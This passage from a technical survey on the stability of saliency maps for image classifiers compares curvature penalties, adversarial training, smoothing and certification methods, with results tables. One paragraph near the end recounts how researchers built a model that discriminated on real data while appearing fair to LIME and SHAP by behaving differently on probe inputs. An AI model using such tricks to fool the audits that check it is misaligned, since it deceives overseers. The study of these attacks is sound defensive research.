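The cross terms between different entries of v average to zero, which leaves the sum of the squared entries of H. If H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then Hv = (2v₁, v₂). Its squared length is 4v₁² + v₂², which averages 4 + 1 = 5, the sum of H's squared entries.

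The program can compute Hv with two backward passes, without writing out H. The first pass gives the gradient, and the second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with v, which is a single number.

Estimating the curvature norm with a single random vector gave an error of only about 6 per cent in the tests, and averaging over a batch of images reduced it further. If all the curvature lay in one direction, a single estimate would be less than half the true norm 38 per cent of the time. The small error therefore suggests that the curvature of these networks is spread over many directions.

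### What each change achieved on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues trained one small network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, in 145 configurations. They then measured the average correlation between the gradient maps of each test image before and after adding Gaussian noise. These are some of the results for noise of 2.5 per cent of the input range:

| Training | Setting | Accuracy (%) | Correlation |
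|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | No weight decay | 85.75 | 0.32 |
| Weight decay, ReLU | 0.0005 | 88.63 | 0.45 |
| | 0.005 | 86.10 | 0.62 |
| | 0.01 | 81.41 | 0.64 |
| Softplus, no weight decay | β = 10 | 85.61 | 0.34 |
| | β = 1 | 85.60 | 0.61 |
| | β = 0.5 | 84.51 | 0.67 |
| Hessian penalty, β = 10, no weight decay | ζ = 10⁻⁷ | 85.65 | 0.60 |
| | ζ = 10⁻⁵ | 85.56 | 0.84 |
| | ζ = 10⁻³ | 82.40 | 0.94 |
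| All three | Weight decay 0.0005, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.24 | 0.73 |
| | Weight decay 0.0005, β = 5, ζ = 10⁻⁵ | 87.75 | 0.83 |

Each change helps by itself, and moderate settings reduce accuracy slightly or not at all. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the combination that gave a correlation of 0.73 with other, steadier attribution rules. It raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

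They conclude that combining the methods works best, which is true if accuracy counts too. But nearly all the gain in stability came from the Hessian penalty. With β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶ but no weight decay, the correlation was also 0.73, and accuracy was 85.74 per cent. Adding weight decay raised accuracy by 2.5 points but did not improve stability.

The Hessian norm is also a poor predictor of how much a map's pattern changes. A network with strong weight decay (0.005, β = 10) had an average Hessian norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. A network with a Hessian penalty instead (ζ = 10⁻⁵) had almost the same norm, 8.5, but a correlation of 0.84. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Correlation ignores the size of a map, so shrinking both doesn't improve it.

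All these figures are for random noise. Laplace noise gave similar results, but softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test the trained networks against optimised attacks.

### Curvature relative to the gradient

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, deal with the scale problem by dividing it out. Their normalised curvature is

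C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖₂ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant)

Here f is the training loss, and ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying f by 10 leaves C almost unchanged. A short step δ from x changes the gradient by at most about ‖δ‖ · C(x) times the gradient's length.

Like the Hessian, C has an upper bound that depends on how sharply each activation bends and how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Srinivas and colleagues therefore built networks in which training can control both. They divide the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer by the layer's largest stretching factor, so that none stretches its input. Batch-normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard range, and a trainable value γ caps the stretching factor of each one. Each activation layer has its own trainable β, which sets how sharply it bends.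 The training loss includes a small penalty on the sum of the β values and the sum of the logarithms of the γ values. This penalty needs no second derivatives and doesn't depend on the training images.

The activation function also had to change, because softplus gives a positive value at z = 0 that grows as layers are stacked. Applying softplus n times to an input of 0 gives ln(n + 1)/β, which is about 24 for n = 10 and β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, the output of even a single softplus goes to infinity.

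Centred softplus subtracts the offset:

softplusᵦ(z) − (ln 2)/β

A zero input now stays zero at any depth. The function is still almost a ReLU when β is large, and it approaches the straight line z/2 as β approaches 0. A layer can therefore become linear during training without its output growing out of control.

The comparison included several other methods. Gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient at the training images. Curvature regularisation, or CURE, comes from *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019), who designed it to protect predictions rather than maps. It penalises the Hessian at the training images and estimates it from the difference between gradients at nearby points. Adversarial training trains the network on images altered to raise its loss. Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with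 each method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and averaged two runs:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 | 37.6 | 19.7 | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4 | 38.0 | 18.1 | 70 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.3 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 70 | 160 |
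| Gradient regularisation | 77.2 | 61.1 | 8.9 | 89 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient regularisation | 77.3 | 63.4 | 9.9 | 25 | 350 |
| CURE | 76.5 | 61.3 | 8.9 | 116 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0 | 64.7 | 8.0 | 64 | 500 |

CURE reduced curvature less than any other method, lost the most accuracy and tied for the longest training time. The low-curvature network did much better, but softplus with weight decay reached the same curvature in the standard training time. On this evidence, the low-curvature network's special layers are worthwhile mainly when combined with gradient regularisation, a combination that brought curvature down to 25.

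In a test with random noise, the relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller for the low-curvature networks than for the standard one. But the noise was tiny, with a total length of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half a brightness level per value, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues used noise of about 6 levels. The attacks on predictions in the table also had a length of 0.1. With C = 25, the formula allows the gradient to change by about two and a half times its own length over that distance, so it can't guarantee a stable map.

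### Smooth Surface Regularization

Gradient regularisation reduced normalised curvature to a third, although it penalises only the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting the Hessian of the loss into a part from the softmax and a part from the network's own curvature. The softmax part depends on the gradients, so smaller gradients reduce it.

That part is also what makes a curvature penalty possible for ReLU networks. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, they tested Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which uses a formula by Singla and colleagues. Between kinks, the raw class scores of a ReLU network are linear in the input, but the training loss still curves because it passes those scores through a softmax. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the raw scores, p the vector of class probabilities and y a vector with a 1 for the correct class and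 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is J(p − y). Since J is constant between kinks, only p changes with the input, and differentiating again gives

H = J(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jᵀ

SSR adds a penalty proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, because a step of length δ changes the loss gradient by at most about δ times that eigenvalue. Finding the eigenvalue takes little computation. The middle matrix can be factored as MMᵀ, so with B = JM the Hessian is BBᵀ. This has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BᵀB, which for ten classes is a 10-by-10 matrix, while the Hessian is 3,072 by 3,072.

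With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖², where p is the probability of one class and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two raw scores. This makes SSR very close to a gradient penalty that applies mainly where the network's confidence is low, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The formula doesn't include the kinks, where the gradient map of the raw score jumps. If SSR steadies that map, it must do so indirectly, through smaller gradients or other changes to the network during training.

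Wang and colleagues compared SSR with adversarial training and IG-NORM, a method that searches during training for a nearby image with very different Integrated Gradients and penalises the difference. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with each method and ran the same top-k and manipulation attacks as in their first experiment on 500 images. The last four columns are again areas under the curve for cosine distance (lower is better):

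| Training | Accuracy on training images (%) | Hours per epoch | Gradient map, top-k | Gradient map, manipulation | Integrated Gradients, top-k | Integrated Gradients, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not listed | Not listed | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SSR | 81.2 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

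(As in that first experiment, the gradient maps here are multiplied by the input.)

IG-NORM's maps hardly changed, but its network misclassified half of its training images. Wang and colleagues had meant to compare networks with the same training accuracy, but they found that IG-NORM converged slowly and was sensitive to the random starting weights. They reported the best of several attempts. A network that has learned little may have stable maps because there is little to explain, so this result doesn't show that IG-NORM would be as stable at normal accuracy.

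A different problem with the comparison with adversarial training is that the training images were barely altered. They could differ from the originals by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The weakest attack in the test could change every pixel value by 2, a distance of about 111, which is more than 400 times as large. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training gave much better results when pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as expected, since 0.25 is then 255 times as large relative to the image. The table therefore shows SSR's advantage only over a very weak form of adversarial training.

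Strengthening the SSR penalty didn't necessarily make the saliency maps more robust on some measures, such as top-k intersection. Training accuracy after 25 epochs also fell from 81 to 62 per cent as the penalty's weight rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Why adversarial training also steadies maps

Adversarial training alternates between two steps, neither of which uses saliency maps. For each training image, it first searches for the change, within a small size limit, that raises the loss most, usually by taking repeated steps along the gradient (projected gradient descent). It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

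Adversarial training should still make saliency maps more robust because it shortens the gradient. To a first approximation, a change of length ε in the image can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇f‖, so training against such changes works roughly like a penalty on ‖∇f‖. If no gradient near the image is longer than G, any two of them can differ by at most 2G. Adversarial training lowers G, which lowers this limit on how much the map can change.

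This argument has a large gap because limiting the gradient's length does not limit how much its direction can change. In the two-unit network from the first section, a tiny step turned the gradient by 45 degrees. Multiplying that network's output by 0.1 makes every gradient a tenth as long, but the map still turns by 45 degrees and would look the same in a viewer that adjusts brightness automatically. The argument also concerns the gradient of the loss, J(p − y), which can be short just because the network is confident and p is close to y, while the gradients of the raw scores may remain long.

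A closer approximation of the loss does depend on curvature. Wang and colleagues add the second-order term, which is at most ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. But for small ε this term is much smaller than the first-order term, so adversarial training does little to reduce curvature directly. They also mention MMR, a method that pushes the kinks of a ReLU network away from each training image. This is a more direct reason to expect steadier maps, because the gradient of the raw score is constant until the input crosses a kink. However, provable defences of this kind don't yet scale to large networks.

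Adversarial training makes the surface smoother, even though the usual argument doesn't explain why. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Under the top-k attack, the average cosine distance for its gradient map was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary ResNet-50 in their first experiment. The overlap with the original top 1,000 pixels was 0.74, compared with 0.24. Cosine distance ignores the length of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone can't account for the improvement. Srinivas and colleagues' normalised curvature, which also discounts length, fell from 271 to 64 with adversarial training.

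### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Recent work treats adversarial training as a starting point and tries to repair its side effects. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, add a smoothing block to the network. A feature map is the grid of activations that one convolutional filter produces. The block blurs each feature map with a fixed Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using trained weights, and adds the result to the original:

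output = A + mix(blur(A))

The block gives more weight to broad patterns, but fine detail still passes through because the original A is part of the sum.

They trained three versions of each network: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with the block after its first stage. The data were Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet). They used a LeNet for Fashion-MNIST and ResNets for the other two, and evaluated maps on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. These are the results for the gradient map:

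| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
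| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The faithfulness test removes pixels and tracks the network's accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, the structural similarity between maps was lowest for the ordinary networks, higher with adversarial training and highest with the block. The block had its largest effect on Imagenette.

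Bhusal and colleagues emphasise relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. Adversarial training made it worse on all three datasets, and they conclude that maps can fluctuate even when the output hardly moves. But the ratio could also have worsened because adversarial training makes the output steadier, which shrinks the denominator. If the change in the map halves from 0.4 to 0.2 while the change in the output falls from 0.1 to 0.04, the ratio rises from 4 to 5, although the map has become more stable.

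Even by this measure, the smoothing block only partly repairs the damage, since ordinary training scores better on all three datasets. The same is true of Integrated Gradients in the main results. However, a later comparison of filters lists the smoothed network's CIFAR-10 value as 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would put it ahead of the ordinary network's 4.25. In that comparison, replacing the Gaussian blur with a mean or median filter beat ordinary training on Imagenette. On Fashion-MNIST, the median filter gave the best value for the gradient map but the worst for Integrated Gradients, so no filter is best in every case.

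They also showed gradient maps of 20 images, 10 each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated the maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network each one came from:

| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
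| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible (%) | 15 | 27 | 58 |

Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and the block added only 0.06 points to ratings with a standard deviation of about 1. The students also gave impressions instead of doing a task with a right answer. They had no way to tell whether a map was correct, and their comments praised maps that matched the object without much noise, so an accurate map of a network that relied on the background would get a low rating.

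In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and 25 on Imagenette, where adding the smoothing block lowered it by another 4. Srinivas and colleagues lost less than one point on CIFAR-100, but their altered images differed from the originals by a Euclidean distance of only 0.1. Bhusal and colleagues let every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.1, which allows a distance of up to 5.5.

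### A larger learning rate, and the limits of attention

Explicit curvature penalties and adversarial training both add computation to every training step. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) estimate that these methods take about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and propose using a larger learning rate instead.

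A larger learning rate steers training towards valleys that are flatter in the space of the weights. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηa, so the steps overshoot and grow if a is larger than 2/η. With η = 0.01, training can settle in valleys with a curvature of up to 200, but with η = 0.1 the limit is 20.

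Saliency maps depend on curvature with respect to the input, so a second step has to connect this to curvature with respect to the weights. For a single unit f = g(wx), the second derivative is x²g″ with respect to the weight and w²g″ with respect to the input. The input curvature is therefore the weight curvature divided by x²/w², and flatness in the weights carries over to the input unless that ratio shrinks. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks, assuming that a similar ratio, summed over the layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises. They also assume that training is close to convergence and that the loss is twice differentiable, which a ReLU network satisfies only between its kinks. They call the framework idealised and rely on experiments to support it.

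The experiments measured how far an adversarial change to the image could alter the gradient maps of a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. For both networks, the larger learning rate gave more robust maps and competitive accuracy with almost no extra training time. Training with an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

Attention maps behaved differently. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and each attention layer computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each patch. People often display these weights as a saliency map. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Their entropy, −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ, is high when they are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated on a few patches.

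Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the lowest entropy a layer can reach determines how far its attention weights can move. For example, if two patches start with weights (½, ½) and the entropy can fall to zero, the weights can become (1, 0), a change of length 0.71. If the entropy can't fall below 0.5, they can only reach about (0.8, 0.2), a change of 0.42. A layer that always spread its attention evenly would be perfectly stable, but its weights wouldn't show which patches mattered more.

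Zhai and colleagues had earlier derived a lower limit on the entropy that falls roughly exponentially as the layer's key and query weights grow. In the new experiments, those weights grew with the learning rate, so the larger learning rate that steadied the gradient maps could also make the attention maps easier to disturb. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a kernel-based form whose weights don't have to sum to 1, the larger learning rate improved the attention maps too. They present this as a check on the cause, not a finished remedy.

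The entropy result describes how far the weights could move in principle. It doesn't limit the size of the change to the image, so a low minimum doesn't by itself mean that an invisible perturbation can cause a large shift, and that part of the claim depends on the experiments.

### Smoothness away from the training images, and scale

The Hessian penalty, SSR and CURE all act only at or near the training images, so the surface could remain rough elsewhere. In a possible sign of this, Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, even with gradient regularisation. Normalised curvature, however, differed by only 2 to 15 per cent.

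The gap probably exaggerates the problem. Once a network has fitted its training images, p is nearly equal to y, so the loss gradient J(p − y) is close to zero on those images whatever the shape of the decision surface. The softmax part of the Hessian shrinks for the same reason, and taking the ratio of the two norms removes much of the effect. Dombrowski and colleagues measured their correlations on test images, so the benefit of the Hessian penalty carried over to images the network hadn't seen. But those images came from the same collection as the training set, and images from a different camera or hospital could still fall on a rougher part of the surface.

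Most of these methods have only been tried on small images. These are the largest tests among the experiments described here:

| Method | Network | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian penalty | Six-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 |
| SSR and IG-NORM | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 |
| Softplus with weight decay, CURE and low-curvature networks | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 |
| Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing | ResNet | Imagenette |
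| Larger learning rate | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | Imagenette |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |

Only adversarial training has a result on the full ImageNet collection, which Wang and colleagues obtained with a downloaded network that another group had trained. Low-curvature networks also have not yet been adapted to the self-attention layers of transformers.

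## Testing smoothed explanations under attack and with guarantees

Researchers have attacked saliency maps made by smoothing the explanation and by smoothing the network, and have proved stability guarantees for some of these maps. The guarantees mostly concern averages over noisy inputs, and at ordinary noise levels they cover only very small changes to a photograph.

### Attacks aimed at the smoothed map

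An attacker who knows which smoothing method is used can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues did this in the 2019 comparison described earlier, where both SmoothGrad and β-smoothing made the target map harder to reach. Their search minimised the distance to that map plus a penalty on any change in the network's output. They did not penalise the size of the perturbation and only kept the pixel values within the valid range, so they had to measure afterwards how visible the changes were.

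Wang and colleagues instead limited how much each pixel could change and measured the damage to the map. The cosine distances given earlier come from direct attacks of this kind, and their other measures are less favourable to smoothing. This table lists the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps, averaged over the four limits (higher is better):

| Data and attack | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
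|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-k | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, manipulation | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, top-k | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, manipulation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of averaging helped on ImageNet, but SmoothGrad had the lowest correlation of the four on CIFAR-10. Under the top-k attack, the map's centre of mass moved about three quarters less with Uniform Gradient than with the gradient map on ImageNet, but slightly more on CIFAR-10.

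These attacks ran for only 50 steps, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 against SmoothGrad. Longer attacks might have done more damage, especially to the averaged maps, because the random noise in those maps makes each step less accurate.

### Attacks carried over from the gradient map

Attacking an average of 50 maps takes about 50 times as much computation per step as attacking a single gradient map. An attacker can save computation by finding a perturbation that disturbs the gradient map, in the hope that it also disturbs the displayed map. Wang and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using 200 ImageNet images and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. They attacked only the gradient map and then computed the other maps of the altered images.

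The perturbations changed Integrated Gradients more than SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient. In an example where no pixel could change by more than 4 levels, the attack affected the Integrated Gradients map much as it had the gradient map. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at points along one line from the baseline to the image, while SmoothGrad averages them at noisy copies in all directions around the image. If a small change to the image moves the line across a ridge in the decision surface, many of the gradients along it can change together.

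Wang and colleagues conclude that models with smoothed geometry are less vulnerable to transferred attacks. The experiment supports this only for smoothed explanations, since it did not include a network trained to be smoother. Resistance to transferred attacks is also weak protection, because it helps only against someone who doesn't know which map is shown or lacks the computation to attack it. Anyone with the network's weights and enough computation can attack the smoothed map directly.

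### Shifting and recolouring the image

All of these attacks add a small amount to each pixel. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) also tried non-additive changes and found that combining them with additive ones could still manipulate smoothed maps. Ajalloeian (2023) describes the experiments in a chapter of *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning* that has the same title as the paper.

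The two non-additive changes were spatial transformation, which moves parts of the image slightly, and recolouring. Any altered image equals the original plus some difference, so these attacks differ from additive ones in how they limit the change. For example, a colour photograph might contain an edge 100 pixels long, with brightness differing by half the full range across it. Moving that edge by one pixel changes 300 values by 0.5 each, a Euclidean distance of 8.7. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 2 levels out of 255 gives a distance of only 3.0. A person may notice neither change, but only the second is small in the sense that most defences assume.

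Each attack tried to make the map match that of another image while leaving the network's output almost unchanged and the alteration hard to see. These were the methods under test:

| What was smoothed | Methods | Network and data | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | SmoothGrad, Uniform Gradient, β-smoothing | VGG-16, ImageNet | 320 |
| The network | CURE, adversarial training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 |

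The adversarial training used changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Ajalloeian and colleagues also wanted to test SSR, but they could not reproduce its published results with the available code.

An attack that can shift, recolour and add noise can always do at least as well as one that only adds noise, because it can set the other two changes to zero. Comparing success alone would therefore be unfair. The experiment also measured how visible each alteration was with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person. The attack succeeded to the extent that it brought the map close to the target, in cosine distance, without a high LPIPS score. Ajalloeian reports the outcomes as plots, which support the following ranking:

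| Method | Additive attack | Attack with shifts, with or without recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient | Nearly as close to the target as for the plain gradient map, but with more visible changes | Somewhat closer, with equally or less visible changes |
| β-smoothing | Further from the target than for SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient | Nearly as close as for the plain gradient map, with less visible changes |
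| CURE | Closer to the target than with adversarial training | Only slightly closer |
| Adversarial training | Furthest from the target among the trained networks | Closer, but still well short of the result for the standard network |

β-smoothing best fits the conclusion that smoothed maps are robust mainly against additive attacks, since it resisted them well and then lost most of its advantage. For SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient, the additive attack already reached the target almost as closely as it did without smoothing. What they gained was that the attacker had to make more visible changes.

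This helps reconcile the results with those of Wang and colleagues. Smoothing made the attack harder in both experiments. Under a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, SmoothGrad's ImageNet maps changed much less than plain gradient maps. When the search instead minimized the size of the change along with several other quantities, the attack could succeed by making a larger change.

On average, adversarial training did best relative to its own undefended baseline, although the network had only seen additive changes during training. But it still failed severely on some pictures. In one, the additive attack had almost no visible effect on the network's map, while the combined attack made the map look very similar to the target.

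Ajalloeian concludes that smoothing the network gives more robust maps than smoothing the explanation. The experiment can't establish this directly because the two kinds of smoothing were tested on different networks, datasets and image sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues had found small CIFAR-10 images harder to attack to begin with. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of smoothing to the same network and images.

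### The quality of the maps under test

Ajalloeian also checked whether the more stable maps were still useful. The class test used 60 photographs from MS COCO, a collection with outlines of the objects in each picture. Each photograph contained two objects the network could recognise. The score is the share of the 20 highest-ranked pixels that fell inside the right object, first for the predicted class and then for the other object's class. Ajalloeian measured the maps' sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the weight.

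| Measure | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient | β-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the predicted object | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Inside the second object | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sparsity | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 1.84 |

Averaging over noisy inputs made the maps less class-specific and much less sparse, while β-smoothing made them sparser. Ajalloeian's summary lists all three methods as worse than the gradient map at separating classes, but β-smoothing was slightly better for the predicted object and worse only for the second object.

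According to the summary, all three also have better fidelity. For SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient, the evidence is a difference of about 0.05 between averages over 200 images, with a standard deviation of almost 3. β-smoothing has a larger advantage, but it is still modest compared with the variation between images.

The results for the trained networks were as follows:

| Measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
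|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 5.69 | 0.59 | 1.56 |

The gain in sparsity from adversarial training agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Bhusal and colleagues. The large drops in infidelity are harder to interpret because infidelity is a squared error in the class score. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by 3 leaves its predictions unchanged but reduces its infidelity to a ninth, almost as large a drop as that from standard training to CURE. Since these training methods tend to shorten gradients, some of the improvement may come from scale alone.

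Ajalloeian also ran the weight-randomisation check described earlier, layer by layer from the output. The maps from all three methods of smoothing the explanation stayed similar to the originals for longer than gradient maps did. The gradient map of the adversarially trained network was also highly insensitive. With CURE, sensitivity was somewhat lower than with standard training according to the text, but not significantly different according to the summary table. Ajalloeian warns against using the less sensitive maps to investigate a network's mistakes.

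### Changing a few pixels, or the network itself

An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Another chapter of Ajalloeian's thesis introduces a search that adds the most influential pixels to the perturbation until the map has changed enough, then removes any that aren't needed. In an example with a trailer truck, changing 0.3 per cent of the pixels, or about 150 in a 224-by-224 image, moved the map's focus from the truck to the background. These changes are additive but can be large at each pixel, so a defence tested only against small changes everywhere may not stop them. Ajalloeian also used such an attack to hide a model's gender bias.

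Neither kind of smoothing is designed to stop someone who alters the network to mislead the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues trained a model that discriminated on real data but appeared fair according to two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on altered inputs, and a model can behave differently on those inputs than on real ones. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image, which are also easy to distinguish from ordinary photographs, so it could be open to a similar trick. Training a smooth network doesn't help if the attacker is the one training it.

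### How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for this vote under Gaussian noise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and classify each one.
2. Return the class that wins the most votes.
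3. Use the counts to calculate a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If p is above ½, certify that no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winner.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof shows which classifier would lose votes for the winning class fastest. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. For that classifier, moving the cloud by a distance ρ lowers the probability from p to

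Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ)

This reaches ½ when ρ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since no classifier can do worse, the radius is valid for any network, and the proof does not use the network's weights.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If all N copies get the same class, the lower limit on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/N). With 1,000 copies, this limit is 0.993 and the radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius is only 3.81σ. A larger σ increases the radius in proportion, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images.

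The guarantee from randomized smoothing applies to the vote, so a hospital that wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the vote instead of the original network's single prediction. Randomized smoothing therefore smooths the deployed predictor, even if nobody retrains the network.

### Why a certified prediction can have an unstable map

The certificate guarantees only the predicted class in a neighbourhood of the image. In the two-unit network from the first section, the gradient map turned by 45 degrees between two points with identical scores. A classifier that chose a class whenever that score exceeded 0.5 would make the same prediction at both points, and a certificate for that prediction would not rule out the change in the map.

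Explaining the vote instead of the original network doesn't solve the problem. The theorem implies that Φ⁻¹ of the winning class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which limits the gradient's length but not its direction. The 2F/σ² bound does limit changes in the SmoothGrad map, but at usable noise levels it is too loose to help with photographs.

A certificate for the map requires a bounded quantity. One way to get one is to replace each pixel's score with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the pixel ranks in the top 10 per cent of the map. Each pixel then has its own two-class classifier, and the argument for the vote applies to each one.

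### Sparsified SmoothGrad: a worked certificate

In its simplest form, the Sparsified SmoothGrad of Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, gives the highest-ranked pixels a score of 1 and all others 0, and averages the results. A pixel's average score pᵢ is the share of noisy copies in which it scores 1. The certificate is a lower bound on how many of the map's top K pixels remain in the top K after any perturbation of length at most ρ.

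For example, take a five-pixel image with σ = 0.25, and mark the top two pixels in each noisy map. After many copies, suppose the scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. A perturbation of length ρ can move each score no further than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + ρ/σ)

For the second pixel and ρ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.52 and ρ/σ is 0.4, so the lower limit is Φ(0.12) = 0.55. The other limits follow in the same way:

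| Pixel | Score | Range for ρ = 0.1 | Range for ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.39 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

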